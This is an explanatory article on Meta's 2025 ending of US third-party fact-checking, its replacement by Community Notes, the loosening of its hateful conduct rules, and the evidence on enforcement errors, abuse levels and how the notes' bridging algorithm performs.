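# Meta's 2025 end of US third-party fact-checking and the cuts to its integrity teams

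## How Meta's fact-checking worked and what changed in January 2025

From December 2016 Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, paid outside news and fact-checking organizations to rate the accuracy of posts through its third-party fact-checking program. When a partner rated a post false, Meta labelled it and showed it to fewer people. On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, announced that the program would end in the United States and be replaced by Community Notes, in which volunteer users write and rate short notes that add context to posts. He also announced looser rules on posts about immigration and gender, and a narrower role for the software that enforces Meta's rules. By then Meta had spent several years cutting staff who worked on misinformation and elections.

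### Who the fact-checkers were

Meta started the program just after the 2016 US presidential election, when critics complained that "fake news" was spreading on its platforms. To join, an organization needed a certificate from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which the Poynter Institute, an American journalism nonprofit, had set up in 2015. In Europe, Meta also accepted certification by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network. According to *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025), the IFCN requires fairness, openness about sources, funding and methods, and an honest corrections policy. Independent assessors check whether each applicant meets those standards. Poynter called a certificate "a necessary but not a sufficient condition" for joining Meta's program.

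For years Meta said it had a fact-checking network of more than 100 organizations working in over 60 languages, according to ABC News' *Meta to start testing crowd-sourced fact-checking, based on X example, next week*. The news agency AFP, itself a partner, put the number at 80 in a guide published by Dhaka Tribune, *How Meta’s fact-checking program works* (2025). Ten partners worked in the United States, including AFP, USA Today, Lead Stories and PolitiFact.

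Meta paid partners per article, and only for articles they had linked to a specific post on its platforms. Partners could write about anything else at their own expense. In April 2022 Meta said it had contributed more than $100 million to fact-checking programs since 2016, a figure Fox News repeated after the announcement. Many fact-checkers depended on the money. Stewart and colleagues cite an IFCN survey in which Meta and grants were the two largest sources of revenue for fact-checking organizations in 2024, and only 26.7% of IFCN signatories received nothing from Meta.

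### From suspicious post to rating

Most checks began with Meta's software, which looked for posts likely to be false. It used signals such as user reports, comments expressing disbelief and how fast a post was spreading. During big news events it also searched by keyword, according to Sanders and Catalanello's (2025) account from inside PolitiFact, *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact*. Meta could push a suspected post lower in people's feeds before anyone had checked it, according to its page *How fact-checking works*.

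Fact-checkers chose claims from this supply by their own editorial standards and could add posts they found themselves. Meta asked them to prioritize provably false claims that were "timely, trending and consequential". In the week of the announcement, PolitiFact's picks included a Threads post claiming that 22 states would not certify the election, and a viral image of a "found" child, recirculated with a different town name each time.

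The fact-checker then did ordinary reporting, such as calling sources, consulting public data, and tracing images and video. The fact-checker's organization published the article on its own website. The fact-checker entered the article's address into a Meta interface, which linked it to the post, and chose one of six ratings. Meta defined the ratings, but according to its *Content ratings fact-checkers use*, it did not change the ones that partners gave. The consequences below follow the penalty rules that Meta (2024) published two months before the announcement.

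| Rating | What it covered | What Meta did |
|---|---|---|
| False | Claims with no basis in fact, such as fake quotes, invented events, or real footage passed off as showing something else | Label, steep demotion, no recommendation, no use in ads |
| Altered | Images, audio or video edited or synthesized in a misleading way | Same as for False |
| Partly False | Wrong numbers or dates, or a mix of true and false claims | Label, milder demotion, no recommendation, no use in ads |
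| Missing Context | Material that implies a false claim without stating it, such as a selectively cut clip | Label, generally no demotion, no recommendation, no use in ads |
| Satire | Irony or exaggeration that a reasonable user might take literally | No label or restriction, but a link to the fact-checker's article |
| True | Nothing inaccurate or misleading | Same as for Satire |

Demotion means showing a post to fewer people without removing it. Fact-checkers could not remove posts, and Meta did not remove a post just because it had failed a check. The label linked to the article. Meta also notified people who had already shared the post and warned anyone about to share it.

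Software then looked for identical and nearly identical posts, which received the same label and demotion. Posts that made the same claim in different words generally did not, because a small change in wording can make a false claim true. By August 2023, Media Matters reported, a setting let American users turn off the demotion of fact-checked posts in their own feeds, though the warning labels remained.

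Accounts that repeatedly posted False or Altered content faced further penalties for 90 days. Meta moved all their posts lower in the feed, and lower still if they kept posting such content. It stopped recommending the accounts and might warn people who tried to follow them. Pages, groups and websites also lost the ability to advertise and earn money, which could matter much more to a small publisher than the label on any one post.

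### Appeals and exemptions

A user could contest a rating by correcting the post and asking for a new review, or by disputing the rating with a link to supporting evidence. According to Instagram's help pages, users can make one request per rating, within seven days of the notice. Fact-checkers aimed to answer within three business days, and Meta automatically rejected requests still waiting after 14. If several organizations had rated the post, Meta lifted the penalties only after all of them changed their ratings. A successful appeal removed the label, the demotion and the strike against the account. *How we suggest people on Facebook and Instagram correct posts*, by the British partner Full Fact, warned users that deleting the post would not achieve this, because the strike would remain and the fact-checker would have nothing left to review.

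Meta's *Content that fact-checkers prioritise* ruled out fact-checks of unverifiable claims, trivial errors, clear satire, and statements that were true when made. Media carrying one of Meta's AI labels was exempt from checks on its authenticity, but not from checks on any separate false claim it contained. Opinion was also exempt, but fact-checkers had to decide where it ended. They could rate an opinion piece if they judged that it was "masking" false information, and the Partly False rating expressly covered opinions based on a false premise.

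The largest exemption covered politicians. Facebook (2019) said it did not think it should "referee political debates" or stop a politician's speech from reaching the public. The policy, as quoted by Snopes (2022), defined politicians as candidates, office holders, many of their cabinet appointees, and parties and their leaders. The exemption applied to their words, their advertisements, and any photo or video clearly labelled as coming from them or their campaign. In November 2022, as Donald Trump prepared to announce a new run for president, Meta reminded staff in a memo that a declared candidate counted as a politician, so fact-checkers could no longer rate Trump's statements.

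The one limit was that if a politician shared a link, photo or video that a fact-checker had already debunked, Meta would demote it, attach the fact-check and bar it from ads. Partners could still publish fact-checks of politicians on their own websites, and AFP regularly did, but Meta didn't attach a rating to the post or pay for the article.

### The announcement of 7 January 2025

Zuckerberg set out the changes in a five-minute video, *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, published a longer written version the same day.

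The first change Zuckerberg (2025) announced in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* was that Meta would "get rid of fact checkers" and phase in Community Notes over the next couple of months, starting in the United States. Kaplan added that Meta would remove the setting for adjusting fact-check demotions.

Meta also changed how it enforced its rules. Its automated filters had scanned for violations of any rule. They would now focus on illegal content and what Meta calls high-severity violations, which Kaplan listed as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. Meta would act on lesser violations only after a user reported the post. The filters would also need much higher confidence before removing anything. Zuckerberg acknowledged that "we're going to catch less bad stuff", but said there would also be fewer wrongful removals. Meta had also been demoting posts that its systems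 predicted might break a rule. Kaplan said it would drop most of those demotions and require more certainty before applying the rest.

Meta would phase political content back into people's feeds on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It had stopped recommending this content after users complained that politics was stressing them. The trust and safety and content moderation teams would leave California, and review of US content would be based in Texas. Zuckerberg ended by saying he planned to work with President Trump against foreign governments that were "pushing to censor more".

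### The rules before and after

Meta also changed the rules themselves. Zuckerberg promised to drop restrictions on topics "like immigration and gender", and Meta published the new text the same day. The hate speech policy became a policy on "hateful conduct", as Schneider (2025) recorded in *Meta removes many hate speech protections* for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes in companies' terms. Both versions forbid attacks on people for "protected characteristics" such as race, religion, sex, sexual orientation and gender identity, and sort the attacks into a more severe Tier 1 and a less severe Tier 2. Comparing Meta's February 2024 text with its *Hateful Conduct*, which prints the deletions and additions, shows the differences.

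The old Tier 1 banned describing women as household objects or property, Black people as farm equipment, and transgender or non-binary people as "it". The new text drops the lines on women and on "it". The ban on the farm-equipment comparison is still there, but now appears in a list of harmful stereotypes that also includes blackface and Holocaust denial.

The old Tier 2 banned calling people "mentally ill", "crazy" or "abnormal" because of a protected characteristic. The new Tier 2 still generally bans allegations of mental illness as insults, but permits them when they are based on gender or sexual orientation. Meta's stated reason is "political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality".

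The rules on exclusion gained several exceptions. Users may now argue for keeping people out of military, police and teaching jobs because of their gender, or because of their sexual orientation if the argument rests on religious belief. They may also call for sex- or gender-based exclusion from restrooms, sports and specific schools. The old text allowed such calls only for health and support groups. However, the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to rule on content cases, found that unpublished internal guidance had already allowed calls for gender-based exclusion from sports and bathrooms, so the new text partly made existing practice public.

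Both versions of the policy protect refugees, migrants, immigrants and asylum seekers only from Tier 1 attacks, and both allow criticism of immigration policy, but the new version narrows Tier 1. Tier 1 used to include comparisons with filth and claims that everyone in a group is a thief or a criminal. The new version keeps sexual predation and violent crime in Tier 1 but moves "basic criminality" and "dirtiness" to Tier 2, which does not cover immigration status. So a post calling immigrants in general thieves broke the published rules in 2024 but no longer does, unless it targets them through their nationality, race or another protected characteristic.

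These rules apply to users everywhere. The end of fact-checking applied only to the United States.

### What stayed in place

Meta had always removed the most dangerous false claims, separately from fact-checking, and it kept that policy. The version of its *Misinformation* policy that mentions Community Notes still provides for removing false claims that are likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes. Outside experts, such as health bodies and local human rights groups, help Meta decide what qualifies. Examples include claims that vaccines cause autism, the promotion of bleach as a cure, false dates or places for voting, and unverified claims that immigration agents are at a polling station. According to the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, Meta told the Board that the January announcement had not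 affected these removals.

Meta changed one sentence of its policy on all other misinformation. It used to describe its aim as "slowing the spread of hoaxes and viral misinformation" and pointing users to authoritative information. It now aims to provide "helpful information" where content may mislead.

### The changeover

Meta opened sign-ups for Community Notes in February 2025, according to Engadget's *Meta is entering its post-truth era on Monday*. By 13 March, about 200,000 people in the United States had signed up. Contributors, the users Meta admits to write and rate notes, began testing the system on 18 March, but their notes were not yet public. On 7 April, three months after the announcement, Meta stopped adding new fact-check labels in the United States and the first notes began to appear.

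Under the rules in Meta's *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025), a note can be up to 500 characters long and must include a link. Meta publishes it only if contributors who usually disagree both find it helpful. Contributors can add notes to opinions and politicians' posts, which fact-checkers could not rate. At launch, they could not add notes to advertisements, although fact-checkers had been able to rate them. A note carries no penalty, so the post keeps its full distribution and the account gets no strike.

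Fact-checkers outside the United States continued their work, and Meta reportedly renewed their contracts for 2026 with less funding. In September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America (Mündges, 2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*). Those tests could lead to the end of professional fact-checking there too, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

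## The case for the change, the case against it, and the effect of looser rules

### Meta's reasons

Meta objected mainly to what the fact-checkers chose to check. Kaplan wrote that experts, like everyone else, "have their own biases and perspectives", and that these affected what some of them checked and how. Fact-checkers have time for only a small share of false claims, so if they mostly pick claims from one political side, the program can be unfair even when every rating is right. In his video, Zuckerberg called the fact-checkers "too politically biased" and said they had destroyed more trust than they had created.

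Kaplan also objected to the penalties: "A program intended to inform too often became a tool to censor." Readers could ignore an article on PolitiFact's website, but Meta also demoted posts rated False, so some people who might have wanted to judge those posts for themselves never saw them. Fact-checkers could also rate some opinion pieces, so their view of one premise could reduce the audience for a whole political argument.

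Meta also complained that it was removing too much content by mistake. In December 2024 it was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one to two out of every ten removals may have been mistakes, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). The estimate excluded action against large-scale spam. Even the lower figure would mean hundreds of thousands of wrongful removals a day. Some of these hurt people the rules should have protected. In July 2026, Benjamin Good, a Meta policy director, told an Australian inquiry into antisemitism that Jewish users had complained to him after the attacks of 7 October 2023 that Meta was removing their posts against antisemitism.

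However, the one-in-ten estimate supports the changes to Meta's filters, which Meta could have made without ending the fact-checking program. It is not evidence against the fact-checkers, because they could not remove anything.

Several free-speech advocates welcomed the announcement. FIRE, an American free-speech organization, said the changes closely matched the recommendations in its 2024 report on social media. *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics* (Inserra, 2025) called the changes, including the end of fact-checking, "praiseworthy". Inserra works on free expression at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. EFF, an American digital-rights group, gave more limited support. It was glad Meta had admitted that its automated systems made errors, which had reportedly suppressed a lot of LGBTQ+ content, but it considered fact-checking a useful way to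 answer misinformation without censorship. After reading the new hateful conduct policy, EFF criticized it in a second post.

### The critics' reasons

The fact-checkers replied that Meta was blaming them for its own decisions. Aaron Sharockman, PolitiFact's executive director, pointed out that Meta had set and applied the penalties. If demoting posts amounted to censorship, Meta could have stopped demoting them and kept the labels and articles. It already did almost the same for posts rated Missing Context.

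Kaplan and Zuckerberg also offered no figures to support the charge of bias. A count of ratings by party would not have settled whether the fact-checkers were biased, because one side may post more false claims than the other. The technology blog Daring Fireball (2025) complained that the rest of the announcement gave no specific examples of posts Meta had wrongly removed and would now allow, so readers could not tell whether its platforms would change dramatically or not at all.

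Rights groups were more worried about the new rules on hateful conduct. UltraViolet, All Out and GLAAD, which campaign for women's and LGBTQ rights, set out their objections in *More Hate, Fewer Protections* (Sherman, Toledo and Garfield, 2025). The report cites leaked guidance for moderators that listed statements Meta would now allow, including "Jews are flat out greedier than Christians". It also argues that looser rules can reduce free expression, because people who expect abuse post less. This is the critics' best answer to Meta, because they can accept its goal of more speech and still dispute whether the new rules serve it.

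Yaël Eisenstat, who once led Facebook's work on the integrity of political advertising, said that without regulatory or economic pressure for transparency, "we have no true idea" how much dangerous content Meta acts on (NYU, *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says*).

### Conviction or political accommodation

Meta had good reason to fear Donald Trump. In a book published in September 2024, Trump wrote that Zuckerberg would spend the rest of his life in prison if he did anything illegal in that year's election. After Trump won in November, Brendan Carr, the incoming chair of the Federal Communications Commission, accused Meta in a letter of taking part in a "censorship cartel" and raised the possibility of a government review, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). On the day of the announcement, a reporter asked Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to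 his threats, and Trump said, "Probably." None of this proves that fear drove the decision, and Trump had an interest in taking credit for it.

Zuckerberg was already complaining about government pressure before the election. In August 2024 he wrote to Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, that the Biden administration had pressed Meta to remove posts about COVID-19, including satire, and that he regretted not objecting more openly. He added that Meta no longer demoted posts in the United States while waiting for a fact-check. He sent the letter ten weeks before Trump won, so Trump's victory cannot explain it. But Jordan was investigating Meta at the time, so the letter was also a way to placate a powerful Republican, and it did not propose ending fact-checking.

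The letter is also awkward for Meta because the company assured the Senate Commerce Committee that it makes independent decisions about content, whoever contacts it. If one White House could push Meta into decisions the company later regretted, the next White House could do the same.

The personnel changes came within days of the announcement. On 2 January 2025 Kaplan, who had worked in George W. Bush's White House, replaced Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, as Meta's head of global affairs. On 6 January Dana White, the head of the Ultimate Fighting Championship and a friend of Trump, joined the board. Meta was clearly preparing to deal with a Republican government. But these appointments are weak evidence about who made the decision. Kaplan had been at the company since 2011, and Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so no new director could have forced him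 to make it.

Later that month Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the 2021 suspension of his accounts. The settlement fits a pattern of resolving disputes with the new president, though it came too late to have caused the announcement.

The most direct evidence is the timing. The New York Times, relying on unnamed insiders, reported that Zuckerberg decided on the changes after visiting Trump at Mar-a-Lago in late November and then worked them out with a small group of executives. Ortutay (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking*, that Zuckerberg himself named "recent elections" as a catalyst. He called them a "cultural tipping point", which could mean that he was following either public opinion or the people who had just won power.

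Those who think Zuckerberg was sincere can point to his October 2019 speech at Georgetown University, in which he argued that private companies should not censor politicians. He said in the January video that he still believed this. But his company kept paying fact-checkers for five years after the speech, so it is hard to read the speech as an early objection to them.

Meta had also been backing away from politics. It began reducing political content in Facebook's feed in 2021 and stopped recommending it on Instagram and Threads in 2024. This suggests that Zuckerberg was tired of refereeing political arguments, but not that he was steadily committed to political speech, since those measures limited its reach and the January announcement reversed them.

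The evidence is fairly strong that politics determined when Meta acted and how fast. It reveals much less about what Zuckerberg believed, and he may have welcomed the chance to make changes he already wanted. EFF supported moves towards free expression "regardless of their political motivation", and Meta's motives do not show whether the changes worked.

In April 2025 the Oversight Board criticized Meta for announcing the changes "hastily", outside its regular procedure, and without publishing any prior assessment of their effect on human rights. Sherman and colleagues note that the Board recommended that Meta identify how the changes could harm LGBTQ people, including minors, and that Meta reportedly did not consult civil society groups.

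Meta later gave a more positive account of its dealings with the Board, reporting in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that by the end of 2025 it had made commitments on 80% of the Board's 326 recommendations to date. That figure counts both commitments to implement a recommendation and commitments to explore whether Meta could. At the Australian inquiry, Good defended the purpose of the new rules, saying that Meta had made "small changes" so that people could say what others were already saying in Congress and on the news. This explains Meta's aim but does not address the Board's complaint about the missing assessment.

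### Fewer mistakes or fewer removals?

In May 2025 Meta announced that it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. By August, its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% "on a weekly basis". Meta had switched off some automated systems that made too many errors, given others more signals, and required more certainty before a removal, sometimes with several layers of review.

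A platform can make fewer mistakes just by removing fewer posts, even if its judgment has not improved. For example, if a hypothetical platform removes 1,000,000 posts in one quarter and gets 15% of them wrong, it makes 150,000 mistakes. If it removes 500,000 the next quarter and again gets 15% wrong, it makes 75,000.

Now suppose that users published 1,200,000 rule-breaking posts in each quarter. The platform correctly removed 850,000 of them in the first quarter and missed 350,000. In the second, it correctly removed 425,000 and missed 775,000. Judging the change therefore requires the error rate and the number of missed violations as well as the count of mistakes.

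SMEX, a Lebanese digital-rights organization, raised this objection to Meta's first figure, saying the reduction was a by-product of less proactive enforcement. Social Media Today raised the same objection to the second figure, pointing to a steep drop in Meta's action on bullying.

In December 2025, Meta began publishing an error rate, which it reports as "precision", the share of removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025, worldwide precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By the middle of 2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The December 2024 estimate corresponds to precision of between 80% and 90%, so Meta's accuracy has probably improved, but it is unclear by how much because the earlier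 estimate is a wide range and may have used a different method.

The improvement in accuracy also looks too small to explain a 75% fall in mistakes. If the number of removals had stayed the same, the error rate would have had to fall from 10–20% to 2.5–5%. The worldwide rate was still about 10% in the third quarter of 2025. Unless the United States did far better than the rest of the world, much of the fall in mistakes came from Meta removing less content.

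Precision also covers only pieces of content, not whole accounts. In *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users who appealed often had to deal with more AI.

### Meta's figures on harmful content

Meta removed far less hateful content after January 2025. On Facebook, removals fell from 5.8 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, the lowest number since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. By the third quarter of 2025 they had fallen to 1.2 million, down 79% in nine months. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* reports that when the Australian inquiry asked Good for a plausible explanation, he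 answered, "I truly don't know, and I don't want to speculate."

The fall in removals likely has at least two causes. The narrower rules left Meta with less to remove, and Meta stopped using its filters to look for much of the rest. User reports replaced little of the lost enforcement. In the six months after the change, automated removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million, while the figure for user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*.

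Meta's main defense is that prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to rule-breaking content, has stayed low. A prevalence of 0.07% means seven views in every 10,000. The table gives Meta's figures for bullying and for violent and graphic content. Where Meta's summaries gave no number, the table uses "steady" or "rose" to summarize its description.

| Quarter | Bullying, Facebook | Violent content, Facebook | Violent content, Instagram |
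|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | 0.06–0.07% | Rose |
| Q1 2025 | 0.07–0.08% | About 0.09% | Steady |
| Q2 2025 | Steady | Rose | Steady |
| Q3 2025 | Rose | 0.19–0.20% | Rose |
| Q4 2025 | Steady | 0.15–0.16% | 0.09–0.10% |
| Q2 2026 | Steady | 0.20–0.21% | 0.14–0.15% |

The prevalence of violent content on Facebook roughly tripled in a year and a half. Meta gave a different explanation for almost every change. It attributed the first increase to users sharing more such content and to its efforts to reduce mistakes, and the second to those efforts alone. It attributed the third largely to new training for the reviewers who label the samples, and the 2026 increase to "real world events". The drop at the end of 2025 came after Meta adjusted its automated detection. By Meta's account, the attempt to make fewer mistakes exposed users to more violent content in at least the first half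 of 2025. The later figures are harder to interpret, partly because Meta also planned to start using AI to measure prevalence in its 2026 reports.

Meta told WIRED that the prevalence of hateful conduct had been stable throughout 2025. But Meta counts only posts that break its current rules, so users could see many more of the posts that the new rules allow, such as those calling immigrants thieves, without any change in the official figure. The bullying figure leaves out cases that reviewers can judge only with a deeper understanding of context, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. It also averages over all users, so a large increase in abuse of a small group would barely change it.

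### Outside studies of abuse

Soon after the announcement, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, predicted 277 million more harmful posts a year on Meta's platforms. It got this number by assuming that nearly all of Meta's enforcement in the affected categories would end. Automated removals later fell by about half, so the forecast is best read as an upper limit.

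According to The Jerusalem Post, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that fights antisemitism, examined 337,763 comments posted on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress between 1 January and 7 April 2025. It found that antisemitic harassment had increased nearly fivefold since the change. But only the first six days of that period came before the announcement, which leaves a very short baseline for comparison.

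CCDH published a larger study in June 2026. It used language models to sort nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 50 Republican and 50 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, from the six months before the change and the six months after. Violent threats quadrupled and targeted lawmakers of both parties, as AFP reported in The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Abusive comments rose from about 24,000 to 78,000 in total, according to KSL's *Violent threats against lawmakers surged after Meta eased content moderation, report finds*.

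The total number of comments in the sample also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so the change is smaller when the counts are divided by these totals.

| Type of comment | Before | After | Per 100,000 comments, before | Per 100,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 82 | 136 |
| Hate | 6,900 | Over 30,000 | 314 | About 536 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 714 | 713 |

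As a share of comments, threats and hate each rose by about 70%, and bullying did not change. The raw counts still matter, because more harmless comments do little to reassure a politician who receives four times as many threats. Meta's decision to recommend political content again may also have brought some of the extra traffic. But the second period included the first months of a new and divisive presidency, and the study had no comparison group to separate the effect of the presidency from that of Meta's rules.

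The sorting was also only about 79% accurate. If that means human checkers agreed with 79% of the models' flags, about 16,000 of the 78,000 flagged comments were not abusive. The comparison would still hold as long as the models were equally error-prone in both periods. Meta questioned the conclusions and said it needed to review the research in detail. Ynetnews reported that many of the comments CCDH had highlighted disappeared from Facebook shortly before publication.

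In the ADL's test of Instagram, published in April 2026, researchers reported hateful and extremist content, and Instagram failed to remove 93% of it. This is a serious problem for a system that relies on user reports. However, the ADL chose the content, and some of it may have been allowed under Meta's new rules. There is also no equivalent figure from before 2025, so the test cannot show how much worse enforcement became.

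Sherman and colleagues surveyed 7,032 users in 86 countries. Of these, 72% said that harmful content aimed at protected groups had increased since January 2025, and more than a quarter said they had been targets themselves. As critics had predicted, users also felt less safe expressing themselves, with 77% reporting this. Meta declined to comment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

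The sponsors recruited respondents through their own mailing lists and social media accounts, partly because they worried that trolls would flood a more open survey. They acknowledged that the results were "not generalizable" to all Meta users. They had no earlier survey to compare with, so respondents had to judge the trend from memory, and some questions reminded respondents of the "rollbacks" before asking how they felt. The survey is better evidence of what people who were already worried about the new rules experienced than of how much abuse increased.

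## Whether Community Notes does the work of fact-checkers

A fact-checker could get a false post labelled without anyone else's agreement, but a Community Note appears only if a formula detects enough agreement among volunteers who usually disagree. The formula therefore largely determines which false posts get a note.

### How a note gets published

Contributors must be over 18 and have a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. Their accounts must be more than six months old, with no severe violations, according to the Oversight Board. Meta admits people from a waitlist gradually and at random, which makes it harder for an organized group to join at the same time.

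A contributor writes a note and adds the required link. Other contributors rate it "helpful" or "not helpful" and choose a reason from a list, such as whether the language is neutral. They cannot see who wrote the note or change their rating later, according to *Facebook Community Notes*, a University of Notre Dame page that reproduces Meta's instructions.

If a note gets enough agreement and follows Meta's content rules, it appears as a banner under the post, and users click to read it in full. Meta notifies people who had already reposted the post or commented on it. Contributors can keep rating the note for another two weeks, so it can still disappear. Meta does not demote or penalize the post, and the post's author cannot appeal the note.

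### The bridging algorithm

Meta built its system on X's open-source code. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), who worked at X when it was still Twitter, described the core of it in *Birdwatch*, named after the original version of Community Notes. The algorithm predicts how each contributor will rate each note, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

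- μ is the overall average, or how readily contributors in general rate notes as helpful.
- i_u is the rater's leniency.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness, after allowing for everything else in the formula.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on an axis of disagreement. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The software works out the axis from past ratings alone. In the United States, the axis probably resembles the left-right divide. An expert told the Board that elsewhere it could just as well separate people who support a particular soccer star from people who don't.

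The software finds the values that best fit the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on i_n, the note's helpfulness, is five times the penalty on f_n, its viewpoint, so the software attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as it can before attributing them to helpfulness. In the 2022 version, X published a note if its i_n was at least 0.40. Meta has not disclosed its threshold. It told the Board that it was "not possible to provide an exact number" of helpful ratings a note needs.

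In a simplified example without the penalties, μ is 0.5 and there are two raters, one at +1 and one at −1, each with a leniency of 0.

| Note | Rating from +1 | Rating from −1 | i_n | f_n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked by one side | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Hidden |
| Liked by both sides | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Shown |

For the first note, the formula requires 0.5 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.5 + i_n − f_n = 0. Adding the equations gives 1 + 2i_n = 1, so i_n is 0. For the second note, both ratings are 1, so 1 + 2i_n = 2 and i_n is 0.5.

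Extra support from the same side doesn't raise a note's score, i_n. If nine raters with a viewpoint of +1 rate a note helpful and one rater at −1 does not, i_n is still 0. Twitter's earlier rule would have published that note, because it required only 84% of ratings to be helpful.

The Community Notes scoring formula keeps partisan notes off the platform, but it can also hide true ones because it doesn't measure truth. A well-sourced note about voter fraud can get the same pattern of ratings as a partisan attack, and therefore the same score. A false note could also be published if raters on both sides believed it.

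The notes that do pass seem to persuade people. In a survey experiment by Wojcik and colleagues, Twitter users who saw notes the algorithm had scored highly were about 26% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

Community Notes can fail to show helpful notes. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's code on simulated ratings. When every rater rated every note and opinion was not polarized, the algorithm hid only 1.3% of the helpful notes. With ratings as sparse as those on X, it hid more than 40% in every scenario. In the simulations, 5–20% of raters could also suppress notes they targeted. These figures depend on assumptions about how people rate. Meta told the Board it had not detected coordinated gaming of its own system.

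### What notes have achieved on X

Most of the evidence comes from X, because it publishes its data. Between January 2021 and January 2025, 8.3% of proposed notes qualified for publication under X's rule, and those notes took an average of 26 hours to appear, according to figures that Truong and colleagues cite. The monthly share that qualified fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. In the three days before the 2024 US election, it was below 6%, according to Poynter (2024), which estimated that only about 13% of the notes written in those days were about the election.

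Many notes should stay hidden, so a low share of notes shown is not in itself a failure, but it is more worrying when accurate notes stay hidden. The CCDH found that, for 74% of the misleading election posts that had accurate notes, X never showed those notes to users. Research that the Board cites found that five accounts pushing false information published 1,060 posts at the height of the 2024 Southport riots in Britain, and only one of those posts received a note.

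Two large studies measured what happens when a note does appear. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts from 2023. It compared each post that received a note with a mix of posts whose proposed notes were never shown, weighted so that the mix had spread in the same way as the noted post until the note appeared. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) compared changes in reposts between posts with visible notes and similar posts without them.

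| Study | Measure | Change after the note appeared | Change including the time before the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slaughter and colleagues | Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |
| Slaughter and colleagues | Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Chuai and colleagues | Reposts | −61.2% | −14.9% |

The figures in the last column are much smaller because notes arrive late. In the second study, the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, but posts took an average of only 6.25 hours to collect half of their reposts. If every note had appeared two hours after its post, total reposts would have fallen by an estimated 52.3%. Notes also had a weaker effect on political posts and on posts from influential accounts.

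Not every study found an effect. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found that engagement with misleading tweets fell after X expanded the feature, but no more than engagement with fact-checked tweets that were not misleading. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) contrasts this result with the 61% reduction, which came from the same authors. The two results are compatible because the 2023 study compared tweets from before and after the expansion, rather than following each tweet before and after it received a note. A strong effect that starts after most people have seen a post can easily go undetected in total engagement.

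Receiving a note doesn't seem to make people post less misleading content. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts on X for four weeks before and after a correction. They found no overall change in how many posts, or how many misleading posts, the accounts made. The quarter of accounts with the most misleading earlier posts, as judged by a GPT model, then posted 10.2% more. Meta's old penalties for repeat offenders targeted accounts like these, and Community Notes has no equivalent.

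Contributors also draw on professional fact-checkers' work. At least 5% of English-language notes on X link to a fact-checking organization, as do 7% of published notes, according to research cited by Stewart and colleagues. Their own analysis found minimal reliance on fact-checkers overall. However, 12% of notes that cite a fact-check get published, compared with 8.3% of all notes. The citation may not be the reason, since fact-checkers may choose claims that are easier to settle. Counting links also misses contributors who read a fact-check and then cite its original sources.

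X's Community Notes program is becoming a less useful guide to Meta's. Mündges, citing Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reports that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. Meta told the Board that it does not plan to let AI systems submit notes.

### What Meta's own figures show

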